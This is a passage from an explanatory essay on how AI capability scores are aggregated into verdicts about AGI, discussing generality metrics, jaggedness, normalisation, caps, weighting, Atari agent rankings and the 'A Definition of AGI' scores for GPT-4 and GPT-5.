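The uneven system outranks the even assistant at 60%, ties with it at 80% and falls below it at 100%. Many people equate AGI with the Competent level, so the uneven system is AGI only on the loosest reading. The specialist never gets a general level but keeps its Level 5 in the narrow column.

With only five domains, a required share of 90% has the same effect as 100%, because four out of five is only 80%. "Very high but not 100%" makes sense only for a longer list, and then the result depends on how many of the tasks involve memory.

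The size of a lead makes no difference under this rule. The uneven system's mathematics score could rise from 150 to 1,000 without changing its level. At 80%, its memory score could also fall from 10 to 0 with no effect, because the rule ignores the worst fifth of the profile. That suits someone who thinks every mind has a few gaps, but suits a critic such as Reynolds much less, because the ignored fifth may contain the one ability that the others depend on. Morris and colleagues consider making some tasks compulsory, such as metacognitive ones, but don't settle the question.

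### Measuring breadth on its own

Breadth can be a quantity, although the Levels table treats it as a choice between two columns. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) say that a general system could be not very intelligent, such as an assistant that can do a wide range of things, but only simple ones. They call an agent fully general if it solves every problem up to some level of difficulty, so their definition needs no list of domains.

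They plot the share of problems an agent solves, ψ(h), against the difficulty h of the problems, and compute three quantities:

- Capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh, the area under the curve.
- Spread: S = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²), which grows as the agent's successes shift from easy problems to hard ones.
- Generality: Γ = 1/S.

If an agent solves everything up to difficulty 4 and nothing harder, the area is 4 and the integral of h ψ(h) is 8. The spread is then √(16 − 16) = 0, and generality is infinite. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also rescale generality to run from −1 to +1, where 0 means that the agent does equally well at all difficulties. Three invented patterns, on problems with difficulties from 0 to 10, show how the quantities come apart:

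| Problems solved | Capability | Spread | Rescaled generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All up to difficulty 4, none above | 4 | 0 | +1 |
| Half at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| A tenth at every difficulty | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The agent that solves half the problems is more capable than the agent that solves all the easy ones, but less general. The agent that solves a tenth has a smaller spread than the agent that solves half, so its unscaled generality is higher, although it can do far less. An agent that solves nothing has a spread of zero. Generality therefore gives little information about a system unless its capability is also reported.

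Under this definition, if two agents are both fully general, the more capable one solves every problem the other solves, so it dominates. Ranking two systems requires a further rule only if at least one of them is not fully general.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the metric to people, other animals and machines in 13 analyses, on tasks including mazes, letter puzzles, object recognition, chess and video games. In nine of the 13, the correlation between capability and rescaled generality was within 0.2 of zero, so an agent's capability revealed little about its generality. The highest correlation, 0.92, was for object recognition, and they suspect that the experiment's design may have caused it.

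Some individual results resemble the AlphaFold case on a small scale. In one test, 48 people and 12 programs continued letter sequences. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions solved some difficult sequences and scored high on capability, but they missed easy sequences with other patterns and were less general than most of the people. People can be uneven too. Of the 496 who tried the mazes, about 13% did worse on the easy ones than on the hard ones.

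The metric depends heavily on the measure of difficulty. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that classify iris flowers, switching the measure of difficulty changed the correlation from −0.32 to 0.11 and made a different program rank as the most general. The metric also depends on the choice of problems. AlphaFold might well look general if it were tested only on protein targets, since it would tend to succeed on the easier ones and fail on the hardest. If the test also included letters and spreadsheets, AlphaFold would fail trivial problems and solve very hard ones, which is the pattern that lowers generality most.

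*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) instead measures unevenness across a list of tasks. It converts each score into the number of standard deviations above or below the human average and clips extreme values, for example at 3 and −3. The standard deviation of the clipped scores is the jaggedness index. In the paper's worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 on a mathematics contest and −1.02 on a set of visual puzzles, for an average of 0.49 and an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47, for an average of 1.38 and an index of 0.91, so its performance was both higher on average and more even. The paper offers these figures only to illustrate the method, and two tasks are far too few to describe a model.

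An index of 0 means a system is equally good, or equally bad, at everything. A specialist at 3 in one of five tasks and −3 in the rest has an index of 2.4, and so does a system at 3 in four tasks and −3 in the fifth. The index measures how uneven a system's scores are, so it can't show which of two systems is more capable. Morris, Altman and colleagues intend it to accompany a level of AGI, which they now describe as a floor of general capability with spikes above it. They also allow for valleys of weaker performance, so the floor isn't a system's lowest score, and how many tasks count as "most" remains open.

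### Ten faculties without a total

Google DeepMind's cognitive framework of March 2026 goes further and produces no overall level. Burnell and colleagues name eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. The human sample gets the same instructions and tools as the AI system. The tasks should be private, so that a system cannot have seen the answers in training, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results.

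The framework is still a proposal. Its published profiles describe hypothetical systems, and good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues announced the framework together with a public Kaggle competition to build the missing tests. *A Definition of AGI*, by contrast, reduces its ten domains to a single score.

Even without a total, Burnell and colleagues draw one overall conclusion from a profile. They write that a system lagging behind humans in even one faculty clearly cannot match the generality of human intelligence. That makes the weakest faculty decisive, which is stricter than the "most tasks" rule in the Levels table. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share is surely higher, but most people would still fail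 a test that required matching the median on every faculty.

### When someone needs one answer

Morris, Altman and colleagues argue that separate scales are useful in practice because a system's floor and its spikes indicate different risks. A model that is very persuasive but poor at facts poses a different risk from one that is good at hacking but easy to talk out of its safeguards. A rising floor may mean that a system is gaining the mix of skills needed for a complex attack. The researchers also suggest that uneven systems will tend to complement workers while smooth ones replace them. Nobody has tested these hypotheses with the index, but an average would hide the differences they depend on.

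An obvious objection to separate scales is that many people need a single verdict. A shopper choosing an assistant may not want to study a chart with ten bars, and Morris, Altman and colleagues concede that jaggedness profiles might confuse users. A judge has to decide whether a contract's AGI clause applies, and a forecasting question needs a date on which it resolves.

Separate scales can sometimes meet the needs of lawmakers and forecasters. A law could cover general systems at Level 3 or above and narrow systems at Level 5 in a dangerous field, without ranking one kind against the other. Forecasters could give a separate date for each level of general system. Both solutions still require someone to decide what percentage counts as "most".

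Researchers who favour separate scales also use a single threshold when they need one. Legg, who helped to write both the Levels paper and the cognitive framework, is also a co-author of *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which discusses what might follow AGI. The paper defines AGI as roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, equivalent to Level 2 in the general column, and leaves finer distinctions out of scope. By that definition, current models are superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) must far surpass humans on virtually all tasks, which explicitly excludes AlphaFold. Genewein and colleagues see no need for exact thresholds because they treat intelligence as a continuum and only need AGI and ASI to be far apart on it. That is reasonable for discussing long-run trends, but a court would still have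 to decide how many tasks count as "most".

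## Choosing the domains and a common scale for scores

A court that had decided how many tasks count as "most" would still need a list of tasks and a scale for scoring them. Testers make both choices before they apply any aggregation rule, and either choice can change which system ranks first.

### Which domains go on the list

AlphaFold scores zero on any list of domains that omits protein structure. Neither the ten faculties of Burnell and colleagues nor the ten domains of *A Definition of AGI* include protein structure, because both lists start from what human minds do. Lists that draw their tasks from occupations might include it, but only as a small part of a few scientists' jobs.

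A list of domains can just as easily favour specialists. *AtariBench* (2026) tests general models, which handle both images and text, on games for the Atari 2600, an early home console, and compares them with agents that each trained on a single game. These specialised agents were available for 16 games and came first on 14. If the list had included one spreadsheet task for every game, they would have scored zero on half of it.

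How a tester divides a field also matters. AlphaFold's later versions suggest a natural split of protein structure into single chains, groups of chains, and proteins bound to other molecules. If each part gets its own row in an equal average, protein structure's share of the total weight rises from 20% to 43%, three times that of writing. The table shows the three invented systems' average scores on several lists, assuming that a system scores the same in each part of a split domain.

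| List of domains | Specialist | Even assistant | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original five | 100 | 40 | 88 |
| Without protein structure | 0 | 40 | 85 |
| Protein structure split into three | 214 | 40 | 91 |
| Mathematics split into three | 71 | 40 | 106 |

Splitting mathematics into, say, algebra, geometry and probability moves the uneven system from second place to first, although no system's abilities have changed.

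Real rankings are usually less sensitive to the choice of tests. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026) uses 22 tasks to rank ten models that classify recordings of brain activity. Rankings from random sets of five tasks had a median correlation of 0.92 with the full ranking (1 means the same order), but the correlation ranged from 0.67 to 0.99 depending on the tasks chosen. *AcuityBench* (2026) tests whether models can judge how urgently a patient needs care. Leaving out one source of test cases moved GPT-5-mini from third place to eighth, while Claude Opus 4.7 stayed first and Llama 3.3 70B stayed last.

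*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) argues that adding a copy of a task should not affect a ranking. Its alternative to the plain average, Nash averaging, treats evaluation as a game between two players. One picks systems and wants high scores, and the other picks tasks and wants low ones. The weights come from the game's equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing their mix of systems or tasks. When the method was applied to Atari results, humans tied with the best agents.

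On the invented profiles, Nash averaging puts about 60% of the weight on memory and 8% on protein structure, and all three systems then average exactly 40. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) calls this kind of weighting adversarial task selection, and also objects that ignoring copies gives testers no way to make an important task count for more. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) defends ignoring copies because it lets testers include every test they have without first removing overlaps, which are a real problem with language models. Ignoring copies seems right if a list has three algebra tests because they are easy to write, but it discards useful information if the list has three because users do a lot of algebra.

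### What each scale does to a superhuman peak

The simplest scale is each test's raw score, but the units of Atari scores have little in common from game to game. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists reference scores of −20.7 for random play and 14.6 for a human player in Pong, compared with 24.9 and 69,571.3 in Private Eye. An average of raw scores from the two games would therefore depend almost entirely on Private Eye.

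A *human-normalised score* puts both games on one scale:

(agent's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score)

Researchers usually give the result as a percentage, so random play scores 0 and the human reference scores 100. An agent with 400 points in Breakout, where the human reference is 30.5 points, would score about 1,383. The same 400 points in Private Eye would score about 0.5. The invented profiles use a scale of this kind, with no upper limit, so superhuman scores count in full.

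Scoring systems by their percentile among people hides how far they exceed the best person in the sample. A system that barely beats that person and one that is a thousand times better both outperform 100% of the people. Scores also depend on who is in the sample. Compared with ordinary adults, the evenly capable assistant might score near the top on protein structure, level with the specialist.

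A *capped score* keeps the human-normalised scale but replaces every score above a ceiling with the ceiling itself. The ceiling is often 100, and the scale usually has a floor of 0 for systems that do worse than random play. These are the average scores of the three systems over the original five domains:

| Cap | Specialist | Even assistant | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40 | 88 |
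| 200 | 40 | 40 | 88 |
| 100 | 20 | 40 | 74 |

Without a cap, the specialist ranks first because of one score. It beats the uneven system only if the cap is above 440, ties with the even assistant at a cap of 200, and comes last at a cap of 100. A cap suits someone asking whether a system has reached human level in every domain, but not someone who needs only the specialist's one skill.

Even when scores are capped, the ranking depends on how the domains are divided. With a cap of 100 and protein structure split into three rows, the specialist averages 43 and overtakes the even assistant again.

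### Which human sets the standard

Normalising also requires a choice of reference, and an average can depend on it. Fleming and Wallace warned in 1986, in *How not to lie with statistics*, that arithmetic means of normalised benchmark results lead to mistaken conclusions. Suppose system X scores 10 and 100 on two tests, and system Y scores 20 and 50. Dividing each score by the reference system's score on the same test, then averaging, gives:

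| Reference | Average of X | Average of Y |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Y | 1.25 | 1.00 |

Whichever system is the reference ranks lower. A textbook section, *IMD4 Choosing the Right Mean*, has a more extreme example in which each of two computers appears 5.05 times as fast as the other when the other is the reference. Fleming and Wallace recommend the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root. This mean is 1.00 for both systems in both rows. Critics reply that a consistent order can still be wrong, since the computer with the better geometric mean may take longer to run all the programs.

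The invented specialist's average is just as sensitive. If testers replaced the competent human with laboratory measurements as the standard for protein structure, and those measurements scored 500 on the old scale, every protein score would fall to a fifth of its old value. Even without a cap on scores, the specialist would average 20, the even assistant 34 and the uneven system 72.

Papers describe the standard human reference for Atari differently, though they all use the same scores, published in 2015. *Improving Weak World Models* attributes them to a professional player, other papers to an average human, and Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, to a beginner. Toromanoff and colleagues found that human world records on these games have a median of about 4,400% on the usual scale, where the reference scores are 100%.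 Rainbow, a leading agent of the time, had a median of about 200% on that scale, above the human reference, but 4.2% when measured against world records. It beat the record on two games.

Some rankings are less sensitive. *OpenMHC* (2026), a benchmark for models that analyse data from wearable devices, tried different reference models and different limits on extreme scores, and the same three models stayed on top.

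### Whether a point means the same thing everywhere

Even with an agreed reference, ten points in one domain may not be worth ten points in another. An *ordinal scale* gives only an order, like finishing places in a race. On an *interval scale*, equal differences also mean the same thing, so a temperature step from 10 to 20 degrees equals one from 20 to 30. *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* (2022) points out that a mean involves adding values, which an interval scale allows.

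If scores are only ordinal, a score of 100 could equally be labelled 10, provided that the order stays the same. Taking the square root of every invented score preserves the order within each domain, but the averages become 8.8 for the uneven system, 6.3 for the even assistant and 4.5 for the specialist. The specialist therefore falls from first place to last without any cap.

Researchers who evaluate search engines disagree about how much it matters whether the measures they average are interval scales. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021) considers averaging other measures a serious problem and proposes replacing each value with its rank position. *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* (2022) requires only that differences in scores be meaningful for the underlying attribute the tester cares about. For example, the same job grades could have one set of numbers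 for salary and another for how much people value the income.

On the second view, a tester who cares about hours of work saved can convert every test score into hours and then average them. General capability has no agreed equivalent to convert scores into. The distance from random play to a human reference may not work as a common unit, because it may be a small step in one domain and a huge one in another. Some benchmark designers avoid the need for a common unit by ranking systems separately on each task, as *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026) does, and averaging the ranks.

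### How Atari agents changed places

The choice of statistic reversed a ranking on Atari games. Researchers introduced the Arcade Learning Environment in 2013 to test whether one learning algorithm could become competent at many games. The usual list has 57 games, and an algorithm learns each one separately. By 2019 the best agents had very high average scores but still learned almost nothing on a few games.

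In 2020 DeepMind announced Agent57, the first deep reinforcement learning agent (one that learns by trial and error with a neural network) to beat the human reference on all 57 Atari games. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) compares it with several earlier agents, including MuZero and R2D2. The scores below are human-normalised percentages, apart from the last row. The 5th percentile is taken over games, so it reflects how an agent does on its weakest games.

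| Statistic | Agent57 | MuZero | R2D2 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,766.25 | 5,661.84 | 4,622.09 | MuZero |
| Median | 1,933.49 | 2,381.51 | 1,935.86 | MuZero |
| Mean with a cap of 100 | 100.00 | 89.92 | 94.33 | Agent57 |
| 5th percentile | 116.67 | 0.03 | 50.27 | Agent57 |
| Games above human level | 57 | 51 | 52 | Agent57 |

MuZero comes first on the mean and the median and last on everything else. (Badia and colleagues write that Agent57 has a higher median than R2D2, but their own table puts R2D2 slightly ahead.)

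MuZero's mean depends heavily on its highest scores. It scored 27,469% on Beam Rider, which alone adds 482 points to the mean over 57 games. On Venture it did no better than random play. Raising its Venture score to human level would have added less than 2 points, so a developer trying to increase the mean had almost no reason to work on that game.

The median hides failures differently, because it depends only on the middle of the list. *The Reactor* (2017) criticized the median because an agent with no points on Montezuma's Revenge, a game that is hard to explore, got the same median as one with 2,500. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) points out that developers can also raise the median by tuning an algorithm for the games near the middle.

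Badia and colleagues therefore preferred the capped mean for describing general performance, because it emphasises the games on which an agent is still below the human reference. They looked at low percentiles for the same reason. They had a stake in these measures because they had designed Agent57 for the games its rivals did badly on. But the benchmark was meant to test general competence, which supports their choice, and they published the other statistics too. They also conceded that MuZero's results showed how much Agent57's average could improve. One weakness of the comparison is that they ran most of the agents themselves but copied MuZero's scores from its own paper.

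A cap also deals with games that leave little room above the human reference. In Skiing, random play scores −17,098.1, the human reference −4,336.9 and perfect play −3,272, so no agent can exceed a human-normalized score of about 108%. Without a cap, improving from human-level to perfect play in Skiing adds about 8 percentage points to an agent's total, less than half a percent of what MuZero gets from Beam Rider.

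Agent57 needed a great deal of practice to beat the human reference on every game. It passed the reference on 51 games within 5 billion frames of play, but on Skiing only after 78 billion. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) shows how much a score depends on the amount of practice. On the game Alien, Agent57 had 3,094 points after 1 billion frames, less than half the human reference of about 7,128, and 252,890 after 90 billion. A newer agent, MEME, had 83,683 after 1 billion. Agent57 would therefore rank well ahead of MEME on this game by final score, but behind it at equal practice.

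### What researchers report now

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommended different statistics, partly because training runs vary so much. Researchers often trained an agent only three to ten times per game. On a set of 26 Atari games with short training, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that a reliable median would take 50 to 100 runs. They suggested two summaries, both with 95% confidence intervals:

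- The *interquartile mean* pools all runs on all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to peaks than the mean and needs far fewer runs than the median.
- The *optimality gap* is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target, usually human level. Anything above the target counts as zero shortfall.

If no score is below random play, the optimality gap is 100% minus the capped mean. Using the figures in the Agent57 table, the gap would be 0 for Agent57, about 6 points for R2D2 and about 10 for MuZero.

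The interquartile mean discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores, so it would ignore the six of 57 games on which MuZero fell short of the human reference. For the invented systems, dropping each one's best and worst domain gives a rough equivalent. The specialist then scores 0, the even assistant 40 and the uneven system 93, which hides both the specialist's one skill and the uneven system's poor memory. Agarwal and colleagues found that the ranking of real agents changed with the statistic, and they regard the best choice as an open question.

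Many researchers now report several statistics side by side. *From Observations to Events* (2026) gives the mean, median, interquartile mean and optimality gap, and plots the share of runs above each possible score. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the interquartile mean of human-normalised scores with 95% intervals.

In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) use all four summaries to evaluate an agent called Wayfarer on ten games. Badia and colleagues had singled out these games because progress on them was slow, so the list concentrates on weaknesses. With human level at 1, Wayfarer's mean is 0.54, its interquartile mean 0.65 and its median 0.69. Lintunen and Machado infer that a few bad games pull the mean down. A rival agent, DreamerV3, does better on the mean than on the other measures, helped by an exceptionally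 high score on Beam Rider.

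## Averaging: strengths make up for weaknesses

The mean score on the Atari games gives every game the same weight. A tester can also give some domains more weight than others, and the *weighted arithmetic mean* covers both cases:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A weighted average adds up wᵢxᵢ across domains, where xᵢ is a system's score in domain i, wᵢ is that domain's weight, and the weights sum to 1. A system that loses points in domain i can make up for them by gaining wᵢ/wⱼ times as many in domain j. With equal weights, ten points gained in mathematics make up for ten lost in memory. If memory weighs three times as much as mathematics, making up for the same loss takes thirty points in mathematics.

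Averaging lets strengths make up for weaknesses at the same rate at every score level. A fall in memory from 100 to 90 lowers the average as much as a fall from 10 to 0, although the first leaves a slightly forgetful system and the second leaves one with no memory.

The ranking of the three invented systems depends on the weights as well as the cap. The table gives the weight one domain would need for each result to hold if the other four domains split the rest equally.

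| Result | No cap | Cap of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist beats even assistant | Protein structure above 8% | Protein structure above 40% |
| Specialist beats uneven system | Protein structure above 17.5% | Never |
| Even assistant beats uneven system | Memory above 69% | Memory above 62.5% |

With a cap, the uneven system ties with the specialist on protein structure and leads everywhere else, so no choice of weights can put the specialist ahead. The even assistant beats the uneven system only if memory makes up nearly two thirds of general capability, which hardly anyone believes. People who still rank the uneven system lower because it forgets everything probably want the other abilities to count for less when memory is missing, rather than a larger weight for memory. No weighted mean can make the value of one ability depend on another.

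### When adding scores is justified

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), a standard text in decision analysis, sets out when a sum can represent someone's preferences. With three or more domains, and leaving aside some technical requirements, the person's trade-offs between any two domains must not depend on the levels of the others, a condition called mutual preferential independence. If it holds, the person can put each domain on a suitable scale and add the results.

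Suppose a manager wants an assistant for a month-long project. One candidate scores 80 on planning and 40 on speed, and the other scores 40 on planning and 80 on speed. If both remember everything from day to day, she prefers the planner. If both forget everything overnight, a month-long plan is useless, so she prefers the faster one. No sum of their scores can reproduce both choices. The candidates' memory scores are equal in each comparison, so memory adds the same amount to both totals and cannot change which is larger. This holds for any weights and however each domain's scale is stretched or squeezed.

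Keeney and Raiffa have a stronger condition for choices under uncertainty. Suppose one coin toss gives either a system with full marks in both reasoning and memory or a system with neither, and another gives either a system with only reasoning or one with only memory. Each ability has a 50% chance of turning up in both tosses, so anyone who adds scores must be indifferent between them. Someone who thinks that reasoning is of little use without memory would choose the first.

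Whether abilities depend on each other in this way is partly a factual question, and *A Definition of AGI* gives reasons to think they do. It describes its ten domains as "deeply interdependent" and compares a mind to an engine held back by its weakest components, but it still adds the ten scores together.

### How the AGI score works

*A Definition of AGI* defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its cognitive abilities. Its list of domains comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human cognition. The theory is based on more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying quantities that may explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. It groups narrow abilities, such as mentally rotating a shape, under broad ones, such as visual processing. Since around 2000,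 the designers of almost all major intelligence tests that clinicians give one-on-one have drawn on it. Kevin McGrew, who helped develop the theory, is a co-author of the AGI paper.

The paper turns the broad abilities into ten domains worth 10 points each, and divides each domain into smaller tasks. It specifies the tasks without fixing a dataset, so anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. Different graders may reach different totals. Many tasks come with pass marks:

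- **Common sense (2 points).** The system must exceed 85% on one benchmark and 80% on another, with no partial credit.
- **Science (2 points).** Top marks in the Advanced Placement exams, which American school students take for college credit, earn 1 point for one subject and 2 points for two. A third subject adds nothing.
- **Induction (4 points).** The system solves Raven's Progressive Matrices, a pattern-completion test, once with the puzzles described in words and once with images. Each version earns 1 point from the 50th percentile of people and 2 points from the 90th.
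- **Visual reasoning (2 points).** The system must exceed 80% on each of five benchmarks, including ClockBench.
- **Avoiding invented facts (4 points).** The system must give false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, without searching the internet.
- **Long-term memory storage (10 points).** The tester presents stories, faces, phone numbers or procedures, then asks about them in a new session after two days' or a week's worth of other experience.

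The paper usually treats a benchmark result as necessary but not sufficient. It also asks graders to try reworded questions, in case a developer has trained the system on the test.

Because of the pass marks, real progress may not raise the score. Adam Khoja, a co-author of the AGI paper, and Laura Hiscott report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025) that GPT-4o scored 43.8% on part of SPACE, one of the five visual reasoning benchmarks, and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, compared with a human average of 88.9%. GPT-5 still earned nothing for visual reasoning. A model that reads only half of the clocks correctly would also earn nothing, even if it were perfect on the other four benchmarks.

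### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

The paper grades two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. Each domain is worth 10 points.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture (1) |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | None |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Induction (2), adapting to changed rules (1) |
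| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Visual (3), auditory (2), linking sight, sound and text (1) |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything (10) |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Invented facts (4), fluency (2) |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Perception (2), reasoning (2), generating images and video (1), scanning (1) |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds (1), voice (1), rhythm (1), musical judgment (1) |
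| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic (7) |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **43** |

An earlier version of *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 a total of 58%. Its summary table listed 5 points for working memory, but the detailed scores added up to 4, and the current version uses 4.

GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in every domain and higher in some, so any set of positive weights would rank it higher. The weights affect only the size of the gap and the distance left to AGI. The paper weights the domains equally to prioritise breadth, but says that other weights could be reasonable. If each weight could be anywhere from 5% to 15%, GPT-5's total could range from 43.5%, with its weak domains weighted most, to 70.5%, with its strong domains weighted most.

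Weighting the domains equally also produces some odd equalities between tasks, such as 1 point each for planning and for moving a mouse pointer quickly. A weakness can also count in several domains at once. Khoja and Hiscott think GPT-5's missing points for induction reflect poor perception of images more than poor reasoning. If so, GPT-5 loses 2 points for weak vision there, 3 in working memory and 6 in visual processing, a total of 11, which is more than the 10 points assigned to vision.

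In August 2026 the *A Definition of AGI* website listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody seems to have published a score for a 2026 model. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* also relies on GPT-5's 57%. Newer models would presumably score higher, but it's hard to guess by how much, particularly on memory.

### What 57% measures

Khoja and Hiscott write in their article's subtitle that AI is "already halfway to AGI". That is true of the points, but the remaining ones may be harder to get. GPT-4 scored zero for processing images and sound, so adding both to GPT-5 accounts for 10 of the 30 points between the models. Khoja and Hiscott sort the missing abilities by the research they require. They expect ordinary engineering to deal with nearly all of them, but think long-term memory storage needs a breakthrough on the scale of OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024. A point for memory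 counts the same in the total as a point for speed, but it may take much longer to gain.

Khoja estimates a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later added a note to the article saying that the latest models had made him more confident in this forecast. Scores rose 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and a straight line through those two scores would also reach 95% in the second half of 2028. This is weak support for his forecast, because two models are too few to establish a trend and extending the line means assuming that models will gain points for memory as quickly as they did for vision.

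The paper warns that the total score could mislead. It describes a system that scores 90% overall but 0% on long-term memory storage, and says a kind of amnesia would severely limit it. Such a system would need full marks in the other nine domains. The paper therefore recommends publishing the whole cognitive profile along with the score. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* re-scores the same profiles with a stricter mean.

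### Why the verdict allows no trading

The AGI score is compensatory only below 100%. Let dᵢ be the number of points a system is missing in domain i. No domain can score more than 10, so dᵢ is never negative. The total is

100 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₀)

A total of 100% requires a full score in every domain, because no domain can score above its maximum to make up for points missing elsewhere. Since the paper reserves the term AGI for a score of 100%, a system that falls short in even one domain is not AGI, however good it is at everything else. This holds for any positive weights, so the choice of 10% for each domain affects only the measure of progress toward AGI.

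The proof relies on both the cap and the threshold. Without a cap, a system could make up for having no memory with superhuman mathematics. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so with the cap, even a model that helps to prove the Riemann Hypothesis can score no higher in that subject.

A lower threshold would again let strengths make up for weaknesses. If AGI required a total of T points, with T between 90 and 100, the weakest domain could have as few as T − 90. At a threshold of 90, the amnesiac system the paper warns about would qualify. A score above 95%, the subject of Khoja's forecast, guarantees only that a system has more than half the points in each domain, so it could still fail several of the memory tasks.

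Strengths can still make up for some weaknesses within a domain. A system can get full marks for science without knowing any biology if it does well enough in physics and chemistry. The paper also counts only two of four history subjects and two of five social sciences.

Even so, full marks are hard to earn. They require, among other things, a 90th-percentile result on Raven's matrices, competition-level algebra, and the ability to pick out the odd part of a piece of music. The paper says that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person, not just anyone with a college degree. Most graduates would probably fall short of AGI by this standard, but it seems fair to describe them with an average that lets good algebra make up for a poor musical ear.

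### Do abilities rise and fall together?

Psychologists have good reason to average people's test scores, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman reported this pattern across schoolchildren's subjects in 1904, and researchers have since found it across many kinds of mental test. They call the quantity that best accounts for it the *general factor*, or g. Since a person with a large vocabulary is also likely to reason well, an average over several tests helps predict how that person will do on a new test.

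The strength of this argument depends on the correlations. Suppose testers put ten scores on the same scale, and every pair of scores has the same correlation r. If a single common factor explains the correlations, the share of the variation in the average that comes from this factor is

10r ÷ (1 + 9r)

With a correlation of 0.5, the share is 91%, and the average is a good measure of what the ten tests have in common. The share falls to 53% with a correlation of 0.1 and to zero with no correlation. High correlations also make the choice of weights less important, because people who do well under one set of weights tend to do well under another.

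*A Definition of AGI* does not use this defence. It weights reasoning no more heavily than anything else, on the grounds that tests of on-the-spot reasoning predict people's results on other cognitive tests but may not do so for AI systems. The list of domains therefore comes from CHC theory, while the equal weights reflect uncertainty about which domains matter most for machines.

Language models show a general factor on the tests that researchers usually give them. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and one general factor accounted for much of this pattern. Larger models tended to score higher on it, with diminishing returns. *A Definition of AGI* cites this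 study and one by Richard Ren and colleagues as evidence that a model's capabilities correlate strongly with the amount of computing used in its initial training. This suggests that the general factor arises because developers who spend more on training get a model that is better at most things a language model can do.

This supports using an average to compare language models, but only on abilities where they differ. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage. If every model fails a test, the scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with anything. Researchers could find a strong general factor in such models' mathematics, reading and knowledge scores without learning anything about memory.

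The argument fails for AlphaFold because the correlations come from a population of language models, and AlphaFold isn't one. It can't write, so its protein score doesn't predict its writing ability. Adding specialists to the population could even reverse some of the correlations. Across the three invented systems, writing and mathematics have a correlation of almost 1, but writing and protein structure have a correlation of −0.67. These systems aren't evidence about real ones, but they show that a general factor can describe assistants well and fail once a specialist is added. Chollet makes a similar point about chess, where skill is evidence of wider ability in a person but not in a program.

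### Two indices that combine benchmarks

Two widely used rankings of language models rely on correlations between scores. One is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from a company that tests AI models. Version 4.0, from early 2026, averaged results from ten benchmarks. At launch, GPT-5.2 led with 51 points, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 49. If all ten benchmarks counted equally, a 20-point lead on one would produce that gap even if the models tied on the other nine.

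An average like this becomes less useful as models master the tests, because a benchmark that every model passes adds the same amount to every score. Version 4.0 replaced three such benchmarks with harder, less familiar ones. Replacing benchmarks can change every model's score even when the models haven't changed, so scores from different versions aren't comparable.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. It assumes that each model has a single level of ability, θ, and that each benchmark has a difficulty d and a steepness a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

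1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

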